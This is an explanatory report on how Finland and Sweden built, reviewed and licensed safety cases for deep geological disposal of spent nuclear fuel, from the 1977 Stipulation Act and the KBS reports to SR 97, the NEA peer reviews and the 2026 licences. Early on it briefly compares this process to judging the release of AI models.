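# Stepwise safety cases and international peer review in the Finnish and Swedish spent fuel disposal programmes

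## What a repository safety case is and who judges it

Spent nuclear fuel is worn-out uranium fuel from power reactors. It is intensely radioactive when it leaves the reactor, and part of that radioactivity lasts for a very long time. Finland and Sweden have both chosen to bury theirs in copper canisters more than 400 metres down in old bedrock, Finland at Olkiluoto on its west coast and Sweden at Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm. *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the Finnish government granted the world's first operating licence for such a repository in October 2026. The Swedish government licensed its repository in 2022 and work on the site began in January 2025, but in July 2026 the Swedish regulator was still reviewing the safety report required before any tunnelling.

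In both Finland and Sweden, a company wrote a safety case, an argument that the repository would be safe. Outsiders criticised it, and the company revised it with more evidence. The state used each version to decide only on the next step. People who judge whether to release an AI model face a similar problem. The developer must show beforehand that the system is safe enough for wider use, with evidence that cannot cover everything it will later do, and somebody else has to check the argument. The Finnish and Swedish programmes have been producing and reviewing safety cases for decades, and the objections and revisions are on record.

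### Why the fuel needs isolation, and why no test can settle the matter

Most of the radioactive atoms in spent fuel decay within a few hundred years. The rest are much less radioactive but decay very slowly. The main report behind the Swedish licence application is *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011), usually known as SR-Site, from the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB). SR-Site estimates that after about 100,000 years the fuel is roughly as toxic, if swallowed, as the natural uranium ore that went into making it, and it is still hazardous then. Direct radiation from the bare fuel falls a good deal within a few thousand years, but in practice it never falls far enough for anyone to stand beside the fuel without shielding. Swedish rules cap the yearly risk to the most exposed people at one in a million and call for an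 assessment that covers a million years.

Nobody can run a trial of that length. Engineers can crush a canister, heat a block of clay or measure the water seeping into a tunnel, and both programmes have done many such tests. But safety depends on how the whole assembly behaves in one particular body of rock, through changes that include ice ages. SKB's reference calculation assumes that the last 120,000-year glacial cycle will repeat.

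Unlike a bridge or an aircraft, a closed repository will have no operator to put things right. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), the nuclear body of the OECD group of industrial countries, warns in *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) that future societies may lose the interest or the means to monitor the site, so the people making the safety case may not count on monitoring. They also may not assume that archives and warning markers will keep anyone from digging there for more than a few centuries. The repository must work passively, and its safety must be demonstrated before the tunnels are sealed. Under the NEA's standard, the safety case must show with "reasonable confidence" that the repository's possible futures stay within limits, but it need not predict which of them will happen.

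### The KBS-3 barriers

Both countries use a design called KBS-3, which dates from a 1983 Swedish report. *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark* (Birgersson, 2016) is SKB's own plain account of the design. The barriers' main task is to keep the fuel completely enclosed in its canister. Their second is to slow down whatever escapes if a canister fails. The designers chose copper and clay, natural materials that last well in the conditions deep underground.

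At the centre is the fuel, solid pellets of uranium dioxide in metal tubes. The pellets dissolve slowly in deep groundwater, so most of the radioactive material stays in place even after water reaches it. The fuel assemblies sit in channels in a cast iron insert, which bears the pressure of groundwater and swelling clay and the force of any sudden shift of the rock along a crack. SKB designed the canister to survive a shift of 5 centimetres across its hole.

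A copper shell 5 centimetres thick fits over the insert to resist corrosion. It works as long as some copper remains everywhere on the surface, so the assessors need to know how fast the shell thins at its worst point. The complete canister is about 4.8 metres long and 1.05 metres across. SKB's *Disposal method and its barriers*, a web page that the company last reviewed in August 2025, gives the canister's loaded weight as about 25 tonnes and describes the insert as steel, whereas the 2011 design uses cast iron.

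Each canister stands in its own hole in a tunnel floor, surrounded by a buffer of bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. Once saturated, the clay lets almost no water through, so dissolved substances can cross it only by diffusion, which is very slow. The swelling closes gaps and cracks, and the clay cushions the canister against small rock movements. The clay must not get too hot, so SKB spaces the canisters to keep the buffer below 100 °C. Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026) reports that the first Finnish hole for a fuel canister, drilled in late August 2026, is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide. A canister of the Swedish width would have about 35 centimetres of clay on every side in a hole that wide.

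More swelling clay, called backfill, fills the tunnels above. Without it, the tunnels would be channels for water, and the buffer could push up out of the hole and lose density.

The rock is the outermost barrier. It keeps people and weather away from the waste and provides stable temperatures, little water movement and no dissolved oxygen. At Forsmark, SKB estimates from its surveys that water-bearing fractures are on average more than 100 metres apart at the planned depth of about 470 metres. That depth is a compromise, because stress in the rock increases further down and makes the holes harder to build. The site also has no ore worth mining, which lowers the chance that somebody drills into the repository by accident. If radioactive atoms did escape, many would stick to fracture surfaces or lodge in tiny pores on the way up. The Finnish repository has the same set of barriers at about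 430 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end*.

These barriers are not fully independent. Groundwater chemistry protects the clay, the clay protects the copper, and the iron supports the copper. If flowing water slowly carried the clay buffer away, corrosive substances would reach the copper shell faster, and SKB acknowledges in its 2011 report that it cannot easily rule out this erosion. SKB therefore breaks each barrier's contribution down into safety functions, meaning jobs that the barrier must keep doing, and checks them one by one over time.

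### Safety case and safety assessment

The NEA defines a safety case as a "formal compilation of evidence, analyses and arguments" that quantifies and supports the claim that a repository will be safe. NEA's *International Experiences in Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* adds that this claim covers the period after closure and beyond the time when anyone can guarantee active control.

A safety assessment is the main analysis in a safety case. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2011 standard, which the NEA reprints, describes it as the systematic analysis of a facility's hazards and of whether the site and design can cope with them. Assessors must quantify how the whole system performs, analyse the uncertainties and compare the result with the rules. They begin with the repository as built, add the processes inside it (heat, water movement, corrosion) and the influences from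 outside (climate, earthquakes, human activity), and calculate how much radiation could reach somebody at the surface.

In its 2011 safety assessment, SKB calculated a dose well below one per cent of natural background radiation, even under several pessimistic assumptions. The figure alone is not persuasive, because readers cannot tell from it whether the models left something out. The rest of the safety case gives reasons to trust the figure. These include several years of measurements at the site, methods for making canisters to specification, simple formulas that can be checked by hand and closely reproduce many of the computer results, and comparisons with copper and clay that have been in the ground for a very long time.

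The international standard also requires a safety case to identify unresolved uncertainties, how much they matter for safety, and how its authors will deal with them. The authors then state how confident they are and why that is enough for the decision at hand. The NEA is clear that this statement binds nobody and that readers decide whether they share the confidence.

The terms "safety assessment" and "safety case" are used more loosely than their definitions suggest. SKB calls its 2011 report a safety assessment, but the international team that reviewed the same work called it a safety case in NEA's *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012). The team had some justification, because the report contains a good deal of the supporting argument as well as the calculations.

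### One decision at a time

In a stepwise programme, each decision permits only the next stage of work, and the company must update the safety case before applying for the stage after that. An early case may use generic assumptions about the rock, but a case for construction needs measurements from the site, and a case for operation needs findings from underground construction. If the evidence is inadequate at any point, the options in the NEA's guidance include postponing the decision to study the problem, looking for a different design or site, and even retrieving emplaced waste before closure.

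In Sweden, SKB filed SR-Site in 2011 to obtain a general licence from the government. The 2012 review team described it as a "preparatory" version of the report that the regulator needs before construction, and accepted that SKB could not yet resolve every issue, provided that it identified them. Some of the missing data would come only from digging, which needed further permission. After the government granted the licence, SKB rewrote the case as *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022), and revised that version in December 2025. The main conclusion, that SKB can build a safe repository at Forsmark, did not change, though SKB (2023) claims to have more scientific and technical data to support it. According to SKB's licensing page, further versions must follow before trial operation, routine operation and closure. Closure also needs its own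 government permit.

Finland arranges the steps differently. The government first issues a decision in principle, a ruling that the project serves the overall interest of society. A construction licence follows, then an operating licence. Even with an operating licence, Posiva, the company that built the Finnish repository, may not start until the regulator has inspected the plant, and it must submit an updated long-term safety case to the regulator within ten years.

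The steps are not equally important, however. The 2012 review team pointed out that the Swedish government's licence would be the last step with broad public involvement, and would settle both the disposal method and the site. Later approvals are narrower and more technical. On paper, a country can still turn back at any stage after the licence, but it would then be reversing a much larger decision.

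### Who proves, who checks, who decides

The industry bears the burden of proof. Under Swedish law, the owner of a reactor is fully responsible for its spent fuel, and the owners jointly set up SKB to meet that responsibility. Posiva belongs to Fortum and Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), the two Finnish companies that run nuclear plants (Nuclear News, *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment*, 2026). The safety case is therefore always written by the party that wants permission, which is the main reason so many other people read it.

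Regulators are the main readers of a safety case. In Finland the regulator is STUK, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority. In Sweden it is the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), formed on 1 July 2008 by merging the Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) and the Radiation Protection Authority (SSI), which had shared the work until then. These regulators both advise and decide. STUK's favourable opinion was a precondition for the Finnish operating licence, and its assessment covered both the plant's operation and the long term, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). SSM advised the Swedish government on the general licence and now decides itself whether SKB may excavate.

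International reviewers give a second opinion. In 2011, at the Swedish government's request, the NEA assembled ten specialists who had not worked for SKB or Posiva on the disposal method or the safety case. SKB could correct factual errors in their report but could not otherwise comment on it. The team assessed whether the case was sufficient and credible by international standards, and SSM was responsible for deciding whether it met Swedish rules.

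The governments make the major decisions. In Finland, parliament must also uphold the government's decision in principle. Sweden has a parallel process under its environmental law. The Land and Environment Court gave the government an opinion on the repository and, after the government had decided, issued the environmental permit and its conditions.

Municipalities can refuse to host these facilities. Eurajoki, where Olkiluoto is located, could have stopped the Finnish project at the decision in principle. Östhammar could have vetoed the Swedish repository, and Oskarshamn could have vetoed the plant where SKB will load the canisters. The Swedish municipalities also decide on local plans and building permits.

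### The main steps, 1977 to 2026

| Date | Country | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Sweden | The Stipulation Act ties the fuelling of new reactors to a safe plan for their waste |
| 1983 | Sweden | The industry publishes the KBS-3 design |
| 1986 | Sweden | SKB submits the first of its three-yearly research programmes for state review |
| 2000–2001 | Finland | Eurajoki consents; the government issues the decision in principle and parliament upholds it |
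| November 2006 | Sweden | SKB publishes SR-Can, a trial assessment using early data from two candidate sites |
| July 2008 | Sweden | SSM replaces SKI and SSI |
| June 2009 | Sweden | SKB chooses Forsmark |
| March 2011 | Sweden | SKB applies for a licence, with SR-Site as its case for long-term safety |
| 2012 | Sweden | The NEA team publishes its review of SR-Site |
| 2015 | Finland | The government grants the construction licence |
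| January 2018 | Sweden | SSM recommends approval; the court wants more evidence on the canister |
| October 2020 | Sweden | Östhammar's council votes to accept the repository |
| December 2021 | Finland | Posiva applies for the operating licence |
| January 2022 | Sweden | The government grants the general licence |
| October 2024 | Sweden | The court issues the environmental permit |
| January 2025 | Sweden | SKB breaks ground at Forsmark |
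| August 2026 | Finland | STUK publishes a favourable safety assessment |
| October 2026 | Finland | The government grants the operating licence |

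## Sweden's 1977 Stipulation Act and the KBS reports, 1976 to 1984

Sweden ran reactors for more than twenty years before its laws dealt with their waste. The first, a small research reactor in a rock chamber in Stockholm, started up in 1954. Kärnavfallsrådet (2017), the council that advises the Swedish government on nuclear waste, found no sign that anyone in the early development work considered where the waste would finally go. On a couple of occasions in the 1950s and 1960s, radioactive waste was dumped in the Baltic, the Gothenburg archipelago and the Atlantic. Parliament passed an Atomic Energy Act in 1956, and the state licensed twelve power reactors under it without any conditions on spent fuel.

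In the 1960s and 1970s Sweden planned to reprocess its spent fuel, dissolving it to recover uranium and plutonium for reuse. A government committee known by its Swedish initials, AKA, studied what to do with the remaining waste, and its work led to a national council for radioactive waste in November 1975. After the election of September 1976, the Centre Party, which had campaigned against nuclear power, formed a government with two parties that supported it. They agreed that new reactors could start if their owners first solved the waste problem. A history published by SKB describes the resulting law as a parliamentary compromise. Opponents of nuclear power could hope that nobody would meet the condition, while supporters could expect the industry to meet it quickly.

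### What the Act demanded

Parliament passed the Stipulation Act in April 1977. It required special government permission to load fuel in any reactor whose owner had not sought final approval by October 1976. Reactors already running, including Oskarshamn 1 and 2, Ringhals 1 and 2 and Barsebäck 1, were exempt. The Act therefore put pressure on the owners of the newest plants, who had paid to build them but could not yet sell electricity from them.

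An owner could qualify by producing a reprocessing contract and demonstrating "how and where an absolutely safe final storage" of the leftover high-level waste could take place, in the unofficial English translation given by SKB. The contract also had to contain terms for keeping up with technical progress. Alternatively, the owner could demonstrate the same thing for fuel that would not be reprocessed.

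The Swedish standard was *helt säker*, which can also mean "completely safe". According to Kärnavfallsrådet, the government's bill required more than general plans and sketches. The owner had to specify the form in which the waste would go underground, the layout of the disposal site and the method of transport. The assessment also had to consider whether natural processes, accidents or acts of war could release the waste into the living environment. To show "where" the waste would go, the owner had to show that a suitable place existed but did not need to have a site ready.

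No argument about the distant future can prove absolute safety, and the Swedish authorities did not require such proof. The US National Research Council discussed this point in *A Review of the Swedish KBS-3 Plan for Final Storage* (1984). By then a new Swedish law had set a softer test, under which the owner's plan had to be a starting point from which a few decades of research were certain to lead to a safe method. The Council thought the change made little difference, because in practice the authorities had already been reading the 1977 Act that way. The test that officials applied was therefore less strict than the Act's wording.

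### From KBS-1 to KBS-3

KBS's *Handling of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1978) reports that the power companies made the waste problem a top priority in December 1976, in response to the government's bill and before the vote on it. Four companies (the State Power Board, OKG, Sydkraft and Forsmarks Kraftgrupp) set up a joint project called KBS, short for the Swedish words for nuclear fuel safety. It worked closely with SKBF, the fuel supply company that the utilities had created in 1972 and that later became SKB.

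KBS finished its first report, KBS-1, which followed the Act's reprocessing route, in November 1977. The State Power Board used it to apply for permission to fuel Ringhals 3, and attached contracts under which the French state company COGEMA would reprocess Swedish fuel at La Hague. In 1978, Forsmarks Kraftgrupp applied for permission to fuel Forsmark 1. In the KBS-1 design, the reprocessing plant would melt the liquid waste into glass and seal it in steel. KBS would then enclose each container in lead and titanium and bury it about 500 metres down in bedrock, in holes packed with a mixture of sand and bentonite clay.

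KBS-2, published in 1978, dealt with direct disposal, the burial of spent fuel without reprocessing. This is harder because the fuel still contains the plutonium and uranium that reprocessing mostly removes, so the barriers must work for much longer. KBS replaced lead and titanium with a copper canister whose walls were 20 centimetres thick, and surrounded it with blocks of compacted bentonite. The thick copper also reduces the radiation that reaches the water outside, which limits the corrosive chemicals that radiation can create there.

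KBS-3 followed in 1983 and also covered direct disposal, which had been Swedish strategy since 1982. KBS halved the thickness of the copper to 10 centimetres and used measurements from boreholes at several Swedish sites. The general arrangement has lasted, but the canister now has 5 centimetres of copper and an iron insert that the 1983 design lacked.

*Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* (1981) summarises the safety argument as it stood between the second and third reports. KBS argued that temperatures and radiation levels would be low enough to rule out unexpected chemical reactions between the waste, canister, clay, rock and groundwater, and that the rock would hold back much of whatever escaped. It calculated that, even under the most pessimistic assumptions, people living near the repository would never receive a higher dose from it than from natural radiation. KBS concluded that the storage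 would be "absolutely safe" and complied with the law.

The earlier dose benchmark is loose compared with the fraction of one per cent of natural background that SKB calculated in 2011. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one is a ceiling for the worst case. Still, an engineer in 1978 could claim complete safety based on a dose many times higher than today's Swedish risk limit allows.

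### The rock near Karlshamn

The government sent the KBS reports out for comment, and the most serious criticism concerned the geology. KBS-1's calculations assumed a large body of rock with few fractures and little moving water. In October 1978 the government concluded that the industry had not yet shown that such a body existed in Sweden, and it required more geological work before approving the applications. The coalition collapsed the same month over nuclear power. *Nuclear politics in Sweden*, a journal article on the period, attributes the fall of two Swedish governments to the climate the nuclear question had created.

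The industry drilled at Sternö, a peninsula near Karlshamn on the south coast, and submitted the results. To judge whether they were sufficient, the nuclear inspectorate SKI consulted eight geologists. According to Folkkampanjen, the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign, seven of the eight found against the industry. SKI nevertheless decided that the drilling met the government's requirement.

Folkkampanjen calls the Karlshamn holes "political bore holes" and charges more broadly that the industry got around the Stipulation Act with silent official consent. Folkkampanjen was a party to the dispute, so its account needs some care. But SKI overrode seven of the eight specialists it consulted on a question within their specialism, and it owed the public a very good explanation. One possible explanation is that SKI was applying the softer reading of the Act, and so was answering a different question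 from the geologists. A geologist asked whether a few boreholes prove the quality of a whole rock mass will probably say no, but an inspectorate could reasonably conclude from the same holes that suitable rock is likely to turn up somewhere in Sweden. However, the government's requirement had been to show the rock, and nobody had told the public that a likelihood would be enough.

Despite SKI's approval, parliament postponed fuelling the reactors until after a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, which Sweden's parties had called in response to the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. The owners then loaded Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1. SKI later described the applications for these two reactors, both of which relied on KBS-1, as the first and only use of the Stipulation Act.

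### What the foreign reviewers examined

The Swedish government also asked for opinions abroad, and *Swedish Nuclear Waste Efforts* describes the response from Swedish and foreign reviewers as strongly supportive on the whole. The best-known foreign review was the National Research Council's review of KBS-2. It examined whether the data supported KBS's claims about the long-term stability of copper canisters in bentonite, and whether Sweden was likely to have a deep site that was large and stable enough, had suitable groundwater, and would keep these properties.

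The council's 1980 *Review of the Swedish KBS-II plan for disposal of spent nuclear fuel* concluded that KBS had adequately demonstrated that the canister and clay could contain the fuel's radioactive material for hundreds of thousands of years. It added that because these man-made barriers were so strong, the "less easily verifiable" geological barriers did not have to be as good as in other countries' disposal plans.

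This reasoning shifts the burden of proof from the rock to the canister, which engineers can make and test. They can weigh, scan and corrode a copper shell in a laboratory, but a borehole samples only a thin column of rock and may miss an important fracture ten metres away. If the reviewers were right, the dispute at Karlshamn mattered less for safety than for politics, at least for a repository of the KBS-2 type. But the two reactors started on the basis of KBS-1, which used a lead and titanium canister, so the favourable verdict on copper does not apply to that design.

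Under this argument, the whole design also depends heavily on the canister. If copper corrodes faster than expected, the rock has to provide protection that the reviewers had not required of it. Copper corrosion later became the most disputed scientific question in the Swedish licensing process.

For KBS-3, the National Research Council concentrated on the overall design of the canister and repository, and on the calculations and data for how the fuel dissolves and how radioactive atoms then travel through the rock. Both processes matter only after a canister has failed. The 1980 review had also covered the movement of material from a breached canister, but by 1984 this was one of the main topics, as the reviewers shifted their attention from whether the barrier would hold to what would happen after it failed. Most of the calculations in later safety assessments deal with the consequences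 of failure.

### Did the deadline produce a proof made to order?

The Act quickly prompted the industry to produce a disposal plan. Before 1976, reactor owners had no legal reason to produce one. With a reactor at Ringhals waiting for permission, KBS delivered its first report about eleven months after the industry decided to make the problem a priority. Folkkampanjen counts from a later starting point and gives nine months. *Model or Muddle*, a scholarly chapter on Swedish waste policy, also says that the Act forced the industry to act quickly.

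Some of that speed came from earlier work. Folkkampanjen points out that KBS-1 elaborated on the AKA committee's earlier proposal of reprocessing, encapsulation and burial under 500 metres of rock. In 1977, KBS therefore had to turn a proposal into a worked design with numbers, which was a large job but more manageable than inventing a method. Such a deadline would probably produce much less in a field where nobody had sketched a solution.

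The charge that the safety proof was written to get the reactors released is strongest against KBS-1. The companies that needed the permission employed the people who wrote the report, and its conclusion repeated the statute's phrase about absolute safety. Sweden also started two reactors on the basis of the report's reprocessing plan, then abandoned that plan for another within about two years of fuelling them.

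The delays also put pressure on the government and SKI. Each month cost the reactors' owners money and hurt the government too, and SKI knew that a negative finding would keep finished power stations idle. No honest assessor could certify that the state's standard had been met, so the state had to either refuse permission indefinitely or interpret the wording generously. It chose the generous interpretation and left the text unchanged.

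The charge is weaker against the programme as a whole. SKI's description of the Act's only application suggests that the industry did not need KBS-2 to start any reactor, yet KBS wrote it and the government sent it out for review. KBS reported that it had spent much of 1980 studying and answering the comments. By then the temporary project had become a permanent division of SKBF, responsible for research on all waste from nuclear power and on dismantling the plants. A company that wanted only the permit could have closed the project. KBS instead changed the waste form, the canister metal and the thickness of the copper, and published a new report with each change, which outsiders could criticise.

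So the deadline seems to have produced a hurried proof and, partly by accident, an organisation that went on improving it. The Act could not ensure this further work, because it no longer bound a reactor's owner once the fuel was loaded, even if the disposal plan later turned out to be poor.

### The 1984 Nuclear Activities Act

Parliament had begun to close that gap in 1981 with a law on financing. Anyone licensed to run a reactor, old or new, became responsible for managing and disposing of its waste safely, dismantling the plant, doing the research this required and having the money ready. The owners also had to draw up a joint research plan. The Council on Legislation, which examines bills before parliament votes, wanted the owners to be liable for the state's costs up to the full value of their remaining assets.

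The Nuclear Activities Act replaced the Stipulation Act on 1 February 1984 and dropped the demand for absolutely safe storage. To fuel a new reactor, an owner now had to present a disposal method that the government could accept on grounds of safety and radiation protection, together with a research programme to complete it. In June 1984 the government accepted KBS-3 on those terms and allowed the owners to fuel Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, the last of the twelve reactors. Parliament had decided after the referendum that there would be no more. The state could therefore no longer put pressure on the owners by withholding permission to fuel a reactor, and its main means of influence became the research programme that the new Act required them to submit every three years.

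## Sweden's research programme every three years and the first international review, 1986 to 2001

Under the 1984 Act, the Swedish state reviewed a research plan every three years. SKB submitted the first in 1986. The plans are called Fud programmes, after the Swedish words for research, development and demonstration. The reviews gave the government some control over SKB, and in 1996 it used this power to require a complete safety assessment before SKB could drill at any candidate site.

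### How the Fud cycle works

The Act requires the reactor owners' joint programme to give an overview of everything that may be needed to handle the waste and dismantle the plants, and to describe in more detail what the owners intend to do over at least the next six years. SKB writes the programme for them and submits it in September of every third year.

The regulator, now SSM, sends the programme out for comment, examines it and passes it to the government with an opinion. An ordinance requires the regulator to examine the planned research, the results so far, alternative methods of handling and disposal, and the measures the owners intend to take. SSM explains in its review of the latest programme, *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2025* (2026), that it is judging whether the plans make it likely that the owners will eventually meet their duties. The government then decides whether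 the owners have done what the Act requires, and it may set conditions for further research.

Approval of a Fud programme does not authorise construction. The advantage of the three-year cycle is that critics get another hearing, though that hearing may achieve little. When SSM asked for comments on the 2025 programme, MKG, a nuclear waste group set up by environmental organisations, referred to its statement on the 2022 programme and said that most of it still applied.

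### Fud 2025 and its critics

The latest cycle began with the government's decision on the 2022 programme in December 2023. By then the government had licensed the spent fuel repository and an extension of the existing repository for short-lived waste. The government required SKB to ask SSM how the next programme should present research on these licensed facilities, and to keep reporting how it would preserve information about the repositories for later generations.

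After three meetings with SSM, SKB submitted a simpler programme with much less detail on the licensed facilities, explaining that it wanted to avoid duplicate review. SKB counts Fud 2025 as its eighteenth programme. Filing every three years since 1986 would make fourteen, so the company is probably counting supplements as well.

SSM invited about 50 organisations to comment. Thirty replied, ten of which said they had no comments. The other twenty included universities, municipalities, state agencies, and groups campaigning for and against nuclear power.

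The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Yttrande om Fud-program 2025* (2025) is one of the more thorough replies. For each heading in SKB's research chapter, the Academy counted the results reported, the results with references, and the further studies planned. Under copper corrosion, for example, it counted 17 results and eight planned items. It counted 271 references in the whole programme, 234 of them from 2022 to 2025, and concluded that SKB had started or finished much of the research it had proposed in 2019 and 2022.

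Spent fuel dissolves slowly only as long as the groundwater contains no oxygen. In abandoned mines around Stripa in central Sweden, deep groundwater that had been in contact with air held about 100 times the normal background level of uranium. The Academy therefore also wanted SKB to consider how air might reach the water around a repository. It would also have liked SKB to discuss what the company would do if national policy changed, for example if Sweden built new reactors, though it accepted that this was outside SKB's present task.

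The Swedish Geotechnical Institute found the programme pared down and general. It asked SKB to summarise how its results had improved knowledge of the site and reduced the uncertainties, which the number of publications does little to show. The Geological Survey of Sweden found the programme less transparent than the previous one and had difficulty judging SKB's priorities. Stockholm University said that openness had declined and that the cuts made the programme harder to review. An anti-nuclear group in Sundsvall objected that SKB treated KBS-3 as the final choice, and so researched details of the method without testing whether it was safe.

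SSM replied that the programme did provide the openness the law intends, and that the cuts followed from the licences. Licensed facilities are under its direct supervision, which includes approving each new safety report. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody is checking the work, but it doesn't really answer Stockholm University's complaint about what outsiders can see and check. Some fifty organisations are invited to comment in the Fud cycle, while supervision takes place mainly between SSM and the company. Milkas (2025), another environmental group, wants the later safety reports to go out for public comment and court review too. SSM's own reviews have shrunk along with the programme, from 228 pages in *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2019* to 74 in the review of Fud 2025.

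In March 2026 SSM advised the government that the reactor owners had met their legal duty. It found the main gap in the plans for SFL, a repository for long-lived low- and intermediate-level waste, including reactor core components. SFL is the last facility in the waste programme without a licence, so SSM does not yet supervise it and relies on the Fud programme to judge the work. SSM's formal opinion, *Fud-program 2025* (2026), proposes a condition that SKB consult the regulator about SFL before writing the 2028 programme. SKB would have to present its plans for developing the technology, its strategy and criteria for finding a site, and its work on the criteria for accepting waste. SSM also wants SKB to aim to have SFL ready in time for waste from the last reactors to close, so that this waste need not go into interim storage. The owners plan to run those reactors until 2045. On 18 June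 2026 the government approved the programme's continuation, as Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026) announced.

### The government demands a full assessment

The Fud cycle involved more decisions in the 1990s, when SKB had neither a site nor a licence. SKB was studying several municipalities to see whether a repository might be feasible there, and planned to choose at least two for site investigations, in which it would drill deep boreholes from the surface. On 19 December 1996 the government ruled that SKB must first assess the long-term safety of the repository. SKB also needed the assessment before it could apply to build the plant that would load the canisters.

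SKB's last comprehensive assessment was from 1983, and its 1991 assessment had dealt only with how the geology contributed to safety. The municipalities that might host the drilling also wanted the authorities and the government to renew their endorsement of the KBS-3 method. The government asked SKB to show that KBS-3 had "good prospects" of meeting the regulators' requirements, a much lower standard than the absolute safety required in 1977.

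Around the time of the 1998 Fud programme, the government also asked for SKB's available geological data, an evaluation of its feasibility studies, its criteria for choosing sites and its plans for investigating them. SKB answered in a supplement. In both cases the government made SKB produce and publish evidence before it went on to the next step.

### SR 97

SKB published the assessment, SR 97, in November 1999. It had not yet chosen any sites, so it assessed three hypothetical repositories using measurements from places it had drilled earlier. It called them Aberg, Beberg and Ceberg. Aberg was based on Äspö on the south-east coast, where SKB has an underground laboratory; Beberg on Finnsjön in Uppland, north of Stockholm; and Ceberg on Gideå in the north.

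SKB began by describing the repository just after closure. It divided the system into fuel, canister, clay and rock, and listed the thermal, hydraulic, mechanical and chemical processes that could change each part. It then calculated what would happen in five scenarios:

- In the base scenario every canister is sound and today's environment persists.
- In the canister defect scenario a few canisters have a flaw from the start.
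- In the climate scenario the climate changes.
- In the earthquake scenario earthquakes shake the repository.
- In the intrusion scenario people disturb the repository, for example by drilling into it.

The defect scenario involved a canister in which SKB had recently replaced the lead filling with a cast iron insert. If water enters through a small hole in the copper, it corrodes the iron, which produces hydrogen and leaves a layer of iron oxide near the hole. The hydrogen suppresses the chemical reactions through which radiation would otherwise make the fuel dissolve faster. In the case SKB called realistic, most of the radioactive atoms could not leave even a defective canister for several hundred thousand years.

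SKB concluded that it could build a safe repository, with substantial safety margins, at a site resembling any of the three. It considered the differences between the sites too small to decide where a repository should go once technical, economic, environmental and social factors were also taken into account.

SR 97 was supposed to help SKB decide what to look for in a site, but it found that three quite different sites would all be suitable. Perhaps the rock matters little when the canister is this good, as the American reviewers had suggested in 1980, but SR 97 hardly tested the rock. Nearly all the canisters and all the clay in the assessment worked as intended, so it would probably have found little difference between sites anyway. The government's advisory council on nuclear waste thought that SKB relied too much on the canister and clay, and that readers could not tell from SR 97 which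 properties of the rock were decisive.

### The NEA team's review

SKI wanted a foreign opinion of SR 97 before it formed its own, so with SSI's agreement it asked the NEA to arrange a review. *An International Peer Review of Safety Report 97* (NEA, 2000) describes a team drawn from waste companies, regulators and independent organisations in several countries, which worked from December 1999 to May 2000. At least two members examined each major part of SR 97. At the end of January the team sent SKB more than 200 questions, followed by three more sets in February. It then questioned SKB's staff at a workshop in Stockholm and visited SKB's two laboratories.

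SKI and SSI sent observers to the workshop, but neither SKI nor SKB checked the team's report before publication. The team agreed not to judge whether the repository was safe, whether SR 97 complied with Swedish regulations, or whether any site was acceptable.

The team found that nothing needed resolving before SKB investigated sites. It praised the KBS-3 design and thought the science advanced enough for the step that SKB wanted to take. It also found a good deal to criticise:

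- SKB had not formally justified its choice of scenarios or explained how a handful of them added up to an overall evaluation of safety.
- It had not documented its models well enough for readers to see how its knowledge of the processes entered the calculations.
- Its estimate of risk, meant as an upper limit, was "of uncertain meaning" both statistically and for showing compliance. SKB had worked from its own reading of very new rules, so the team wanted the regulators to give clearer guidance too.
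- It had not adequately discussed whether meltwater from a future ice sheet could carry oxygen down to the canisters.
- It had not shown how the results would guide the choice of sites or the measurements to make there.

The reviewers admitted that they had not at first seen why the cast iron insert mattered, because SKB had explained it poorly. They found the new canister promising but the evidence for it less mature than the evidence for copper, and asked for more work on how fast the iron corrodes, whether hydrogen makes it brittle, and how large and how common the initial defects might be. They also doubted SKB's estimates of how much fracture surface the flowing water touches, which are hard to derive from borehole measurements. That area largely determines how many radioactive atoms stick to the rock as they travel upward.

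The reviewers also recommended more frequent safety assessments, to keep SKB's staff in practice and to evaluate new findings promptly. SKB did not publish SR-Can, its next trial assessment, until 2006.

The favourable verdict should not be given too much weight, because the team was judging whether SKB knew enough to drill boreholes. SKB could abandon them if the results were bad, and drilling them would supply the site data that the reviewers said the method needed, so only a very serious flaw would have justified refusing. The criticisms were more useful, because SKB would have to deal with them before it applied for a licence.

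### The Swedish regulators and the go-ahead

SKI and SSI reviewed SR 97 together. They drew on the NEA report, about fifteen consultants and twelve statements from other organisations, and wrote a summary for the municipalities and the public, *SKI’s and SSI’s Joint Review of SKB’s Safety Assessment Report, SR 97* (2001). They found nothing that would prevent KBS-3 from meeting their requirements, and considered the method an adequate basis for site investigations.

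The regulators' criticism of how SKB treated possible failures went further than the NEA team's. SKB had assumed throughout that the clay buffer had no initial defects, and had examined too few kinds of canister defect. It had not adequately analysed what would happen if several barriers worked badly at once. The regulators wanted SKB to study such failures partly to find out how much protection the rock itself provides. SKB also had to include the canister's welds in its corrosion analysis, and to account separately for the first 1,000 years after closure, as SSI's rules required.

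The regulators also found that SKB had treated dilution inconsistently. SKB said it did not count the dilution of radioactive substances at the surface as a safety function, because nobody can predict how lakes, soils and coasts will develop, but dilution was a deciding factor in its results for the climate scenario. The regulators told SKB to decide, in consultation with them, what part the surface environment should play in future assessments.

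The harshest outside comments were about earthquakes. The palaeogeophysics department at Stockholm University strongly criticised SKB for leaving out what was known about major earthquakes at the end of ice ages, when melting ice takes its weight off the land. The Geological Survey also saw a likely causal link between melting ice and rock movements, and wanted more research. SKI and SSI agreed that SKB had not adequately described what earthquakes could do to the repository.

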